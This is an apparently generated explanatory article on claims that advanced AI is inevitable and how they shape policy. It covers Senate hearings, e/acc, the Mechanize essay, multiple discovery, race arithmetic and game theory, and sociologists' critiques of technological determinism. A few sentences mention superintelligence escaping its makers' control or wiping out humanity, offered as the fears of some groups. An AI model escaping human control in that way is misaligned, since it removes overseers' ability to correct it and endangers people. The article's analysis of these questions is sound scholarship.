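# How claims that advanced AI is inevitable shape political movements and policy

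## What people mean when they call AI inevitable

Many of the people who build, finance, regulate or fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) call it inevitable. Strictly, to call a technology inevitable is to claim that it will be built whatever people, firms or governments decide. Such claims appear in company essays, political manifestos and legislative hearings, and they bear on whether a government that wants to regulate, slow or ban the technology has any reason to try. But speakers use the word loosely, and two people who call AI inevitable may mean different things.

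People can call AI unstoppable and still want to regulate it. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI rules on 16 May 2023, Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, told the AI researcher Gary Marcus that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" and no way to stop AI moving forward. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that Booker was asking how Congress should go about forming an agency to regulate AI, and had just called it unacceptable for Congress to do nothing. Without that context, his remark sounds like resignation. Marcus accepted only part of the premise. "There are more genies yet to come, from more bottles," he answered, adding that machines that could really improve themselves did not yet exist and that people might never want to go that far. The strength of Booker's claim depends on what "this" refers to, because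 it is much easier to argue that nobody can recall software already in use around the world than that nobody can prevent a system no one has built.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, puts Booker's sentence under the heading "AI is Inevitable", beside industry testimony against laws that would limit the technology's spread. This classification fits only part of what Booker said, because he ruled out stopping AI but not governing it.

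### Five different claims

People use the word for at least five claims:

- advanced AI is possible;
- someone will build it;
- it will arrive by a certain date;
- it will take one particular form, for example the full replacement of human workers;
- law cannot usefully govern it.

The most modest of these claims is that advanced AI is possible, and some philosophers deny even that. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites John Searle among the sceptics who hold that intelligence arises only from biological processes, so no amount of engineering would produce it in a machine. Even if machine intelligence is possible, people may not build it, since many feasible things are never built. Arguments that people will build it usually appeal to motives. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in 1983 that a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence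 transforms human life beyond recognition, was bound to come. In 1993 he added that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work, would give its makers such an advantage that people would do anything to build it first.

Fisher and Severini distinguish this strong position from a weaker one, that the transformation is likely but not certain. Their example of the weaker view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said the outcome depended on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions were probable but neither was guaranteed. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes human-level AI is on the horizon must assume that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone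 who calls it inevitable must be certain of all three. If someone gives each assumption a 90 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73 per cent, which is likely but well short of inevitable. However, someone who says only that AI will come "one day" needs to assume less than Fisher and Severini describe, because steady progress would also produce it, only later.

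An undated prediction is easier to defend, but there is no set time to check it. Vinge did give a date. *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes his 1993 forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts his version of the singularity in the mid-2040s. If a date passes without the event, the forecaster was wrong about the timing but may still be right that somebody will build the technology.

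Some claims of inevitability also cover the form AI will take. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that capable AI is coming and that it will take the form of agents that fully replace human labour, rather than tools that help people work. Someone could accept that capable AI is coming and still dispute the claim about its form, for instance because customers, unions and legislatures have some influence over which products succeed.

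A technology can be unstoppable and still be governable by law. Shortly before he mentioned the genie, Booker compared AI with the car. No legislature was going to send New York back to horses, but several federal agencies regulate cars, and Booker named those responsible for the environment, highway safety and commercial vehicles. The comparison is limited as a guide to AI, because a car needs a factory, whereas digital technology, as *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) observes, can be copied at almost no cost. However, the most advanced models need a great deal of computing power, and Altman told the senators that this would be the easiest place to draw a legal line. He proposed an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also spoke of the industry as heading towards artificial general intelligence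 (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though he said he was not sure how long it would take. His testimony therefore combined a belief that AGI is coming with a good deal of confidence in regulation.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

Saying that advanced AI "will happen" implies that legislators' efforts to prevent it are pointless. Adding "unless governments act" turns the claim into a warning, which is usually meant to get legislators to do something.

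*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, treats catastrophe as close to certain unless governments cooperate to halt or strictly limit development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's current harms, expects the technology to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist and control of research shifts to other people. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, promises abundance through technology and free markets. The paper calls all three deterministic because each describes a future that only its own favoured remedy could redirect.

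They have a point that such texts narrow the options a reader will consider, but the label hides the feature that matters most for policy, which is that the texts assume people can change the outcome. MIRI and DAIR would have no reason to publish demands unless they believed organised people could do so. Andreessen's manifesto also has an unstated condition. He treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, and he would not need to campaign against it if it could not slow progress.

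Leach finds a similar tension in the Senate testimony, where industry representatives presented AI as inevitable but also as fragile enough for heavy regulation to stall it. These claims can both be true if the first means that AI will arrive somewhere in the world and the second means that American companies could easily lose their lead. This reasoning is often a race argument, which holds that restraint is useless or dangerous because a rival will go ahead. How strong it is depends on facts about the rival.

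Even unconditional claims of inevitability tend to leave more room for policy choices than their tone suggests. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water, but they accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. Even if nobody could avoid the endpoint, governments would still decide when it comes and under what rules, and a delay of fifty years would affect people very differently from a delay of two.

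### Prediction and justification

People who call advanced AI inevitable may be predicting that someone will build it, or using that prediction to justify building it themselves. Evidence can support or weaken the prediction, but even an accurate prediction doesn't establish that it is acceptable for them to build it.

Scholars of technology distinguish the theory that technology drives social change in a law-like way from the use that interested parties make of such ideas. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) calls the first "nomological", a term from the political scientist Bruce Bimber, and the second "justificatory", a term from Sally Wyatt's handbook chapter *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). In Dotson's view, the justificatory use closes off political debate, because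 if a change is simply the next stage of technical evolution, nobody in particular is answerable for it. He thinks this use rests on the belief that "can" implies "ought", which he calls logically dubious because it would require every feasible innovation to come about, and promising technologies have failed in the past.

A developer who argues that building advanced AI is acceptable because it is inevitable needs another premise, most commonly that abstaining would change nothing. But if one firm's work makes no difference to the outcome, the firm cannot take credit for bringing the benefits sooner either. Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that works on automating jobs, say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Since this implies that a firm can affect the timing, they need a separate argument that faster is better. They offer one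 based on material abundance and medical cures, but the claim that automation is inevitable does not support it.

A forecast can also help to produce what it forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the standard example of a bank run, taken from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to be first.

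### Determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development shapes society. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum counts for more. Although he criticizes determinism, he credits determinists with paying attention to hard limits that political will cannot remove, such as the energy a machine needs.

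The view has two parts, and a person can hold either without the other. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay in the magazine Technology and Society, treats Senator Bernie Sanders as a determinist because he described AI in an October 2025 video as a force that is going to transform the country. In the same video, Sanders called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy, so that the gains would not all go to a few billionaires. He assumed the technology would have large effects on society but held that politics could decide who gained from them. Héder offers a different kind of determinism, based on lock-in, in which a small number of actors can choose a technological path that later generations are then compelled to follow.

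Most academic opposition to the idea of inevitability comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social choices and institutions shape science and technology, and vice versa. One of its approaches, the social construction of technology, holds that a machine's final form depends on the groups that fought over it as well as on its technical merits. Jedlička borrows a milder image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. These ideas have had little influence outside universities. Technology and Society contrasts the scholarly consensus with the language of nearly every influential American who talks about AI. It quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that determinism, even if mistaken, "has real consequences" once people with influence believe in it.

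### The political movements

Accelerationism is a family of political views that favor speeding up technological or capitalist change. Some accelerationists on the left hoped that pushing capitalism to its limit would lead to a system beyond it. The philosopher Nick Land, an early influence on the movement's right wing, described capitalism as a form of intelligence.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public launch to a tweet in May 2022 by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that intelligence is good at capturing energy, and that people should therefore lean into "the will of the universe". It also calls accurate top-down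 control of such a complex system practically impossible, which is a claim about law and government. The document still leaves room for human decisions to matter, because its physics describes only what is statistically favoured and its stated goal is to help the process accelerate.

Techno-optimism is the view that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and should face few restrictions. Andreessen's manifesto is its best-known statement. Techno-optimists overlap with effective accelerationists (e/acc). 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders.

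Libertarians want the state to interfere as little as possible with individuals and their property. In technology policy, this translates into permissionless innovation, which Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, summed up as the idea that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". Libertarians need not believe that AI is inevitable. Dotson notes that supporters of permissionless innovation, unlike determinists, partly accept that a technology's consequences are not predetermined. They worry that regulation would hold innovation back, which assumes that regulation can affect how technology develops.

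### What kinds of evidence bear on the subject

Essays and manifestos show what their writers claimed and how carefully they hedged it, but not whether anyone in power was listening. Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of several governments but say it remains unclear how the ideas got there. Official records are better evidence of influence because they identify who took up a claim and when. Leach, for example, examined 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. But a phrase in a transcript does not reveal why anyone voted as they did, and it can mislead when read without the sentence that follows, as Booker's genie remark shows.

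The best evidence of how inevitability claims affect opinion comes from experiments. Researchers can show a claim to some people and withhold it from others, then compare the two groups' views on regulation, although a shift in survey answers does not by itself change the law. These experiments can't show whether the claims are true. That requires looking at the history of technologies once called unstoppable and at how AI forecasts that gave a date have turned out. The historical record is biased because people remember technologies like the telephone and the atomic bomb but easily forget those that engineers could have built and didn't. Leaving these out of a count makes inevitability look more common than it was.

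## The argument that advanced AI cannot be stopped

An October 2025 essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil makes the most complete recent case that nobody can stop advanced AI. It ends with a job advertisement for their company, Mechanize: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." The advertisement is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Most of the argument is also much older than the company.

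### From the tech tree to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or an electric light before someone could generate current. Barnett and colleagues call this web of prerequisites the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it. Taken alone, the tech tree only rules out inventions whose prerequisites don't exist yet. It doesn't imply that once people could grind lenses, they had to build a telescope.

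Barnett and colleagues argue that what is possible shapes what people actually build, citing cases in which people arrived at the same technology separately. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues argue that isolated societies converge as well. When the Spanish met the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both peoples had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax officials. The authors infer that a problem often has only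 one efficient solution, and compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like design.

The essay discusses two of the obvious exceptions. Americans nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, and no country has pursued human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that giving up nuclear power cost little because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The essay also lists older failures of control, from the printing press to encryption software. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample but think it is weak evidence, because any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear and cloning has been feasible for only about one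 generation. These exceptions leave a much narrower rule than the one the essay opens with: attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

They then argue that AI fits this rule because machines can in principle perform any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind the others. From the same reasoning, they conclude that AI will replace workers and not merely assist them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Employers would therefore gain by removing workers once human labor limits how much gets done.

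Most of the evidence in this chain is about whether someone invents a technology, while the conclusion is about whether whole economies will adopt it in one particular form. For that conclusion, the essay relies on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how cheaply, which the history of the telephone does little to support.

### Multiple discovery

Sociologists have studied convergence for a century as multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 examples. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. They also thought that inventions could not be known in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a confident prediction that AI will take the form of full automation.

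Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. Part of his evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished at his death, which other scientists later rediscovered. Another argument, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible, was that scientists care intensely about priority, and would have little reason to hurry unless they expected somebody else to make the same discovery soon. On this view, a discovery appears to have a single author because the other scientists pursuing it stopped when they heard it had been made. Wallace, for instance, would have published on natural selection if Darwin had not.

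Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's claim that multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one scientist) are the dominant pattern, but they leave out a qualification he published two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He pointed out that historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many capable people a problem needs before a solution becomes likely within a given time. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Merton was warning funding agencies against trimming research that looked like duplication,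 but his reasoning also suggests that a government could slow a technology by reducing the number of people working on it.

Merton treated a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. If so, removing one exceptional person or laboratory would delay the discoveries but not prevent them.

A historical record full of multiples, meaning discoveries that two or more people made independently, can make discovery look more inevitable than it was. If each possible discovery has an average of one successful discoverer in a given period, and the successes are independent, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. Nobody then makes about 37 per cent of the possible discoveries (e<sup>−1</sup>), exactly one person makes another 37 per cent, and two or more people make the remaining 26 per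 cent. Historians see only the discoveries that somebody made, and about 42 per cent of those are multiples. That share looks like strong evidence that discovery is nearly automatic, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

Large-scale data support Merton's main idea but not this simple model. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, which supports the view that historical context matters more than individual genius. But some breakthroughs had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. If this is because some problems attract many more able people than others, then for the same average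 number of discoverers, more than 37 per cent of possible discoveries would never be made. The measure is also imperfect, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without having found the same thing.

Many able people work on advanced AI, so multiple discovery supports the view that no single firm is indispensable. It gives much less support to the view that the number of firms and their funding do not affect when advanced AI arrives.

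### Completion and competition

The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) is the best-known modern statement of the idea that technologies develop in a fixed sequence. He cited simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and experts' ability to often foresee the next steps in a technology. But he tied technology's power over society to a particular period, when capitalism had released technical change and institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. He 

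thought better institutions could weaken that power.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not require technologies to arrive in a fixed order. Because it is about capabilities rather than particular machines, it can still hold if people neglect one route and reach the same capability by another. It can also hold if they neglect a route for a long time, until general progress in instruments and understanding makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

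Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might keep doing science indefinitely and never develop some technology that they could have developed. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind, and the conjecture does not show that such a ban is impossible. Bostrom also set no date, and he thought his view was consistent with the possibility that, if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution would happen elsewhere, at another time, or not at all. Barnett and colleagues claim much more when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

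The conjecture doesn't explain why people who would rather do without a technology end up with it anyway. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in 2015, which he called "military-economic adaptationism". In his account, societies compete for wealth and military power. Those that adopt technologies that increase either tend to grow, and their rivals must copy them or lose influence, territory or independence. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe used this idea to reconcile determinists with their opponents. He argued that people's choices and quarrels shape a technology within a single firm or town over a few years, but that over continents and centuries, competition filters out the choices that leave a society weak.

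This is probably the best foundation for the inevitability argument, because it explains why convergence should be strongest where Barnett and colleagues say it is, among technologies with large competitive advantages. It also limits the argument. Competition spreads a technology when those who abstain are defeated or copy their rivals. In the past that often took generations, so it offers little guidance about the next ten years unless AI's advantages arrive unusually fast. The pressure to copy also depends on having rivals who are close enough to be dangerous and are not restrained by an agreement. Finally, competition favours technologies that strengthen whoever uses them, and a system that its makers could not control might not do that.

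### Ten developers

Simple arithmetic makes the argument from many developers look almost unanswerable. Suppose ten developers each decide independently whether to build a dangerous system, and each has a 0.2 probability of going ahead. The probability that all ten refrain is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 0.89, even though each developer is more likely than not to refrain.

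The same calculation shows why one firm's restraint seems futile. If one of the ten drops out for good, the figure falls only from 0.89 to 0.87. Given so small a difference, a conscientious executive could decide to stay in the race.

But this result assumes that the developers decide independently, which a law or treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose a common authority makes one decision for all ten developers and says yes with probability 0.2. Each developer still has a 0.2 chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one does falls from 0.89 to 0.2. Imperfect rules also lower that chance a lot.

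| Situation | Chance that at least one developer builds |
|---|---|
| Ten developers decide independently | 0.89 |
| One of the ten withdraws | 0.87 |
| A rule stops eight and leaves two outside it | 0.36 |
| One shared decision binds all ten | 0.20 |
| A leaky rule cuts each developer's chance to 0.02 | 0.18 |

A supporter of the inevitability argument can reasonably reply that developers decide more than once. If the ten developers face the same choice every year under the leaky rule, the chance that someone builds the system within ten years rises to about 0.87. The average wait is about five and a half years, compared with a little over one year with no rule. The leaky rule delays the system but does not prevent it, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues say about barriers in a stream. To prevent the system for good, the rule would have to become tighter as the technology became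 cheaper, or people would have to stop wanting to build it.

How well the model fits AI depends on what the developers have in common. They all need computing power, so a control on it would affect them together. Altman described it to the Senate as the easiest place to draw a legal line. When one laboratory announces a breakthrough, though, its competitors may all become more willing to go ahead, and then the 0.2 is too low.

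### Two players who would both rather wait

Developers also react to one another, so a game is a better model than a sum. In this game, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to build a powerful system. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest form of the race argument made by both governments and firms, in which each side may sincerely regret the race and still be right to take part.

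If the system is dangerous to its own builder, the payoff for building alone might drop from 4 to 2. When B refrains, A then does better by refraining too, since 3 is more than 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it. But if B builds, A still does better by building, which yields 1 rather than 0, so mutual building is stable as well. Restraint was hopeless in the earlier game, but here it can hold if each side trusts the other to refrain.

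Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will refrain. A expects 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from building, so refraining is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. If the payoff for building alone is *T* instead of 2, with *T* below 3, the threshold becomes 1/(4 − *T*). At *T* = 1, a one-in-three chance that B refrains is enough, whereas at *T* = 2.9 A would need to be about 91 per cent sure. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival raise *p*, and evidence of danger lowers *T*, so more of one reduces how much of the other is needed.

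The two players must also agree about the danger. If A thinks that building alone is worth 2 but B thinks it is worth 4, B will build regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will build too. Much of the disagreement about inevitability is about the size of this payoff. Barnett and colleagues would presumably set it near 4, since they expect any country that adopts AI early to pull far ahead, while people who fear that superintelligence would escape its makers' control would set it well below 2.

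Restraint can be worthwhile even with the original payoffs if the rivals face the same choice every year, can see what the other did, and have agreed that a single breach ends cooperation for good. A rival that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Honouring the agreement is then worthwhile for anyone who values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. The calculation fails, however, if the first system gives its owner a lead that nobody can ever close, because there is no later round in which to punish the cheat. The argument therefore depends heavily on Vinge's expectation that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If the advantage is temporary, restraint between rivals looks more like an ordinary problem of arms control.

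### Wheels without carts

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, is the most detailed reply to the Mechanize essay. Drago too has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago uses the term for the belief that technological development is preordained and that those who speed it up are therefore blameless.

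Drago uses one of the essay's own examples, the wheel, to challenge its evidence from isolated societies. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons. The Maya built raised stone roads, one of them almost straight for more than sixty miles, but carried goods along them on foot. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas loaded packs on their llamas but never harnessed them. He adds that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

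A defender of the essay can reply that a wheel is much less useful without oxen, so some of its prerequisites were missing and its advantages were not overwhelming. Handcarts, which need no oxen, weaken this reply but don't refute it. Dafoe's mechanism provides a better reply, because it requires only that societies that adopt a powerful technology spread it, by trade or by force, to those that don't. Wheeled transport reached Mexico with the Spanish. Drago objects that this is diffusion, not invention, and he is right that it contradicts the claim that isolated societies arrive at the same solutions. But AI developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so a single success would be enough for the technology to spread.

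The Mesoamerican case therefore weakens the essay's account of history more than its forecast. But it also reveals a problem of scale, because the parallels between the Aztecs and the Spaniards took more than ten thousand years to emerge, and the two peoples still differed in ways that decided which of them conquered the other. Convergence that loose is compatible with almost any outcome this century.

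### Can anything count against the thesis?

Drago's more serious charge is that the thesis can't be falsified. The essay opens by claiming that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, and later limits this to technologies with decisive advantages. If people judge a technology's decisiveness by whether anyone built it, the claim can never fail, because any technology that wasn't built will count as not decisive. Waiting longer doesn't help, since a defender can always say that the missing technology will be built eventually.

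The thesis could in principle be tested by fixing the criterion beforehand. Someone could ask engineers and military planners how large and how quick an advantage they expect from various technologies, record their answers, and only then check whether governments held those technologies back. If governments had often given up technologies that scored high, the thesis would be wrong. Barnett and colleagues do not set up such a test. They never say how large an advantage counts as overwhelming. They also say that one generation without human cloning is too short to tell us much, but not how long would be enough. Cloning might also have scored higher than they allow if experts had rated it in advance, since a state could have hoped to copy its most gifted scientists.

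Bostrom's conjecture is open-ended in the same way. No observation on a given date could refute it, because a capability that people lack then might still come later. But he explicitly calls it a conjecture and says what its failure would consist of.

A related difficulty is that people can develop replacements for a technology that has no good substitute today. Drago points to wind and solar power, which were long too expensive to replace fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for them anyway, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and renewable energy now competes on cost. Drago hopes that AI designed to assist workers could follow the same path, helped by the very large number of people who would pay for tools that keep them employable. Barnett and colleagues can answer that assistance is useful for now, as both sides agree, but that in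 the long run a system that has to wait for a human will lose to one that doesn't. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his alternative will work, but the energy example still shows that people can create a substitute within a few decades if they choose to pay for it.

Other critics object that the essay treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. States that learned to monitor one another and keep agreements could choose which technologies to pursue, as a single well-run organisation does. The best reply is that such institutions might take generations to build, which will be too late if advanced AI is years away. This reply is strong against anyone who wants to wait for a world government, but weaker against narrower agreements, which in the ten-developer example had to bind only the few actors able to build the system.

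### Why delay and order still matter

Some of the essay's critics accept most of its determinism. *Water Above the Ocean* comes from a self-described technodeterminist who believes that a society's way of producing things largely shapes its politics. It responds to the image of humanity as a stream running into a valley by pointing out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom, and that some has sat in glaciers for over a million years. Its main example is the British Empire, which was too costly to last. America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. An Indian family in 1946 who knew that independence was certain would still have known very little about what they most needed to know.

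The order in which technologies arrive matters for a similar reason. A vaccine is far more useful if it exists before an engineered plague than if it arrives a year afterwards. Drago defends differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The laws of physics don't require tools for attacking computer networks to come before tools for defending them. Bostrom likewise held that the results of obtaining every capability may depend on their order and on the laws and customs at the time.

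The history of AI gives some support to the view that people influence when a technology arrives. Barnett and colleagues calculate that there was first enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, soon after it became possible. But what made it possible also depended on people's decisions. Drago lists several that he thinks brought the technology forward: Google published the design that modern language models are built on, wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. How much later AI would have come without these decisions is guesswork. Drago suggests decades, which is hard to check. A delay of a few years seems more plausible, given how many other people were working on the problem.

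Barnett and colleagues respond that delay is harmful. If full automation would bring medical cures that extend billions of lives, people who might have lived will die with each year of waiting. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts this point and favours getting some technologies, such as self-driving cars, into use sooner. But it objects that their essay barely argues for its claim that the automated world will be good, and it doubts that governments will treat citizens well once they no longer need citizens' work. It notes that rulers of countries that live off oil or minerals often put control of the resource ahead of the population's welfare.

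Delay can also cause harm unrelated to cures. A rule that slows careful developers but not careless ones changes who builds advanced AI first, probably for the worse. In the ten-developer example, a rule that binds eight still leaves a 36 per cent chance that somebody builds it, and the builder would certainly be one of the two developers outside the rule.

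## The case against inevitability from sociologists and historians of technology

Barnett and colleagues treat technologies as things that people find, much as explorers find islands. Most sociologists and historians of technology think this is a mistake. In their *Introductory essay* to a collection of case studies, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) agree with technological determinists that machines change how people live together, though seldom on their own. The stirrup, for example, may have helped to produce feudalism among the Franks, but it had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the determinists' other claim, that technical change follows its own course and reaches society from outside. They think this belief does political harm because it encourages citizens to ask how to adapt to a technology rather than how to shape it.

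Sociologists and historians of technology also doubt the evidence from multiple discovery, in which several people supposedly make the same invention independently. When the historian Edward Constant looked closely at such cases, he found important differences between the inventions. The number of multiple discoveries therefore depends partly on how loosely someone describes an invention. For example, two different devices may both count as "a telephone".

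### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their method from some sociologists of science, who explained true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, some physicists once believed in N-rays, which don't exist. Under this rule, a sociologist can't attribute that belief to ambition and reputation but explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays are real. When the rule is applied to machines, a historian has to find out who thought a design worked, and by what test, instead of explaining its success by saying that it worked.

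Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading design was the Ordinary, whose rider sat on top of an enormous front wheel. A researcher using their method first looks for groups that saw the machine in the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the makers, the young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Young men liked the Ordinary partly because riding it took nerve, while many other people saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call these differing views "interpretative flexibility", and they help explain why makers offered so many designs, with large and small wheels and with pedals and saddles in different places.

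The air-filled tyre shows how such a dispute could end. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the case, John Dunlop thought of his tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, as it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. The racers changed their minds when the tyre turned out to be faster. By about 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted as parts of a bicycle. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure".

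People chose to judge tyres by speed, but the air tyre really was faster, whatever any group thought of it. MacKenzie and Wajcman similarly complain that Pinch and Bijker's approach underplays the material world. Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, also disputed the accuracy of Pinch and Bijker's bicycle history.

### Why missiles became more accurate

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) traced the guidance systems of long-range nuclear missiles, a case with much stronger outside pressure than the bicycle. These systems became increasingly precise during the Cold War. The precision mattered because a missile that can hit another missile's silo makes striking first more tempting. A review published by the American Physical Society (APS, 1994) described it as widely accepted that "technological imperatives" had driven much of the arms race.

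MacKenzie argued that missiles did not automatically become more accurate as engineers learned more. Laboratories had to promote greater accuracy, military services had to want to hit silos as well as cities, and officials had to pay for it. Airlines bought related navigation instruments, but once these were accurate enough to get an airliner across an ocean, the airlines cared more about reliability and cost than further accuracy. Similar equipment therefore developed differently for military and airline customers.

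The Soviet case supports him up to a point. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 rocket and developed significantly different missiles. But both countries ended up able to destroy each other's cities within about half an hour. Institutions greatly influenced the guidance system but had much less influence over whether two hostile superpowers would have nuclear missiles at all.

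The case also suggests why weapons can seem to develop by themselves. MacKenzie found that designers often tried to keep their work opaque to politicians. A minister who sees only the finished missile has little chance to notice the decisions behind it.

### Systems that become hard to change

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the determinists and their critics. He argued that a technical system gains "momentum" as it acquires factories, along with trained staff, investors and customers who have reasons to keep it going. People can steer a young system fairly easily, but decades later it may shape their choices instead.

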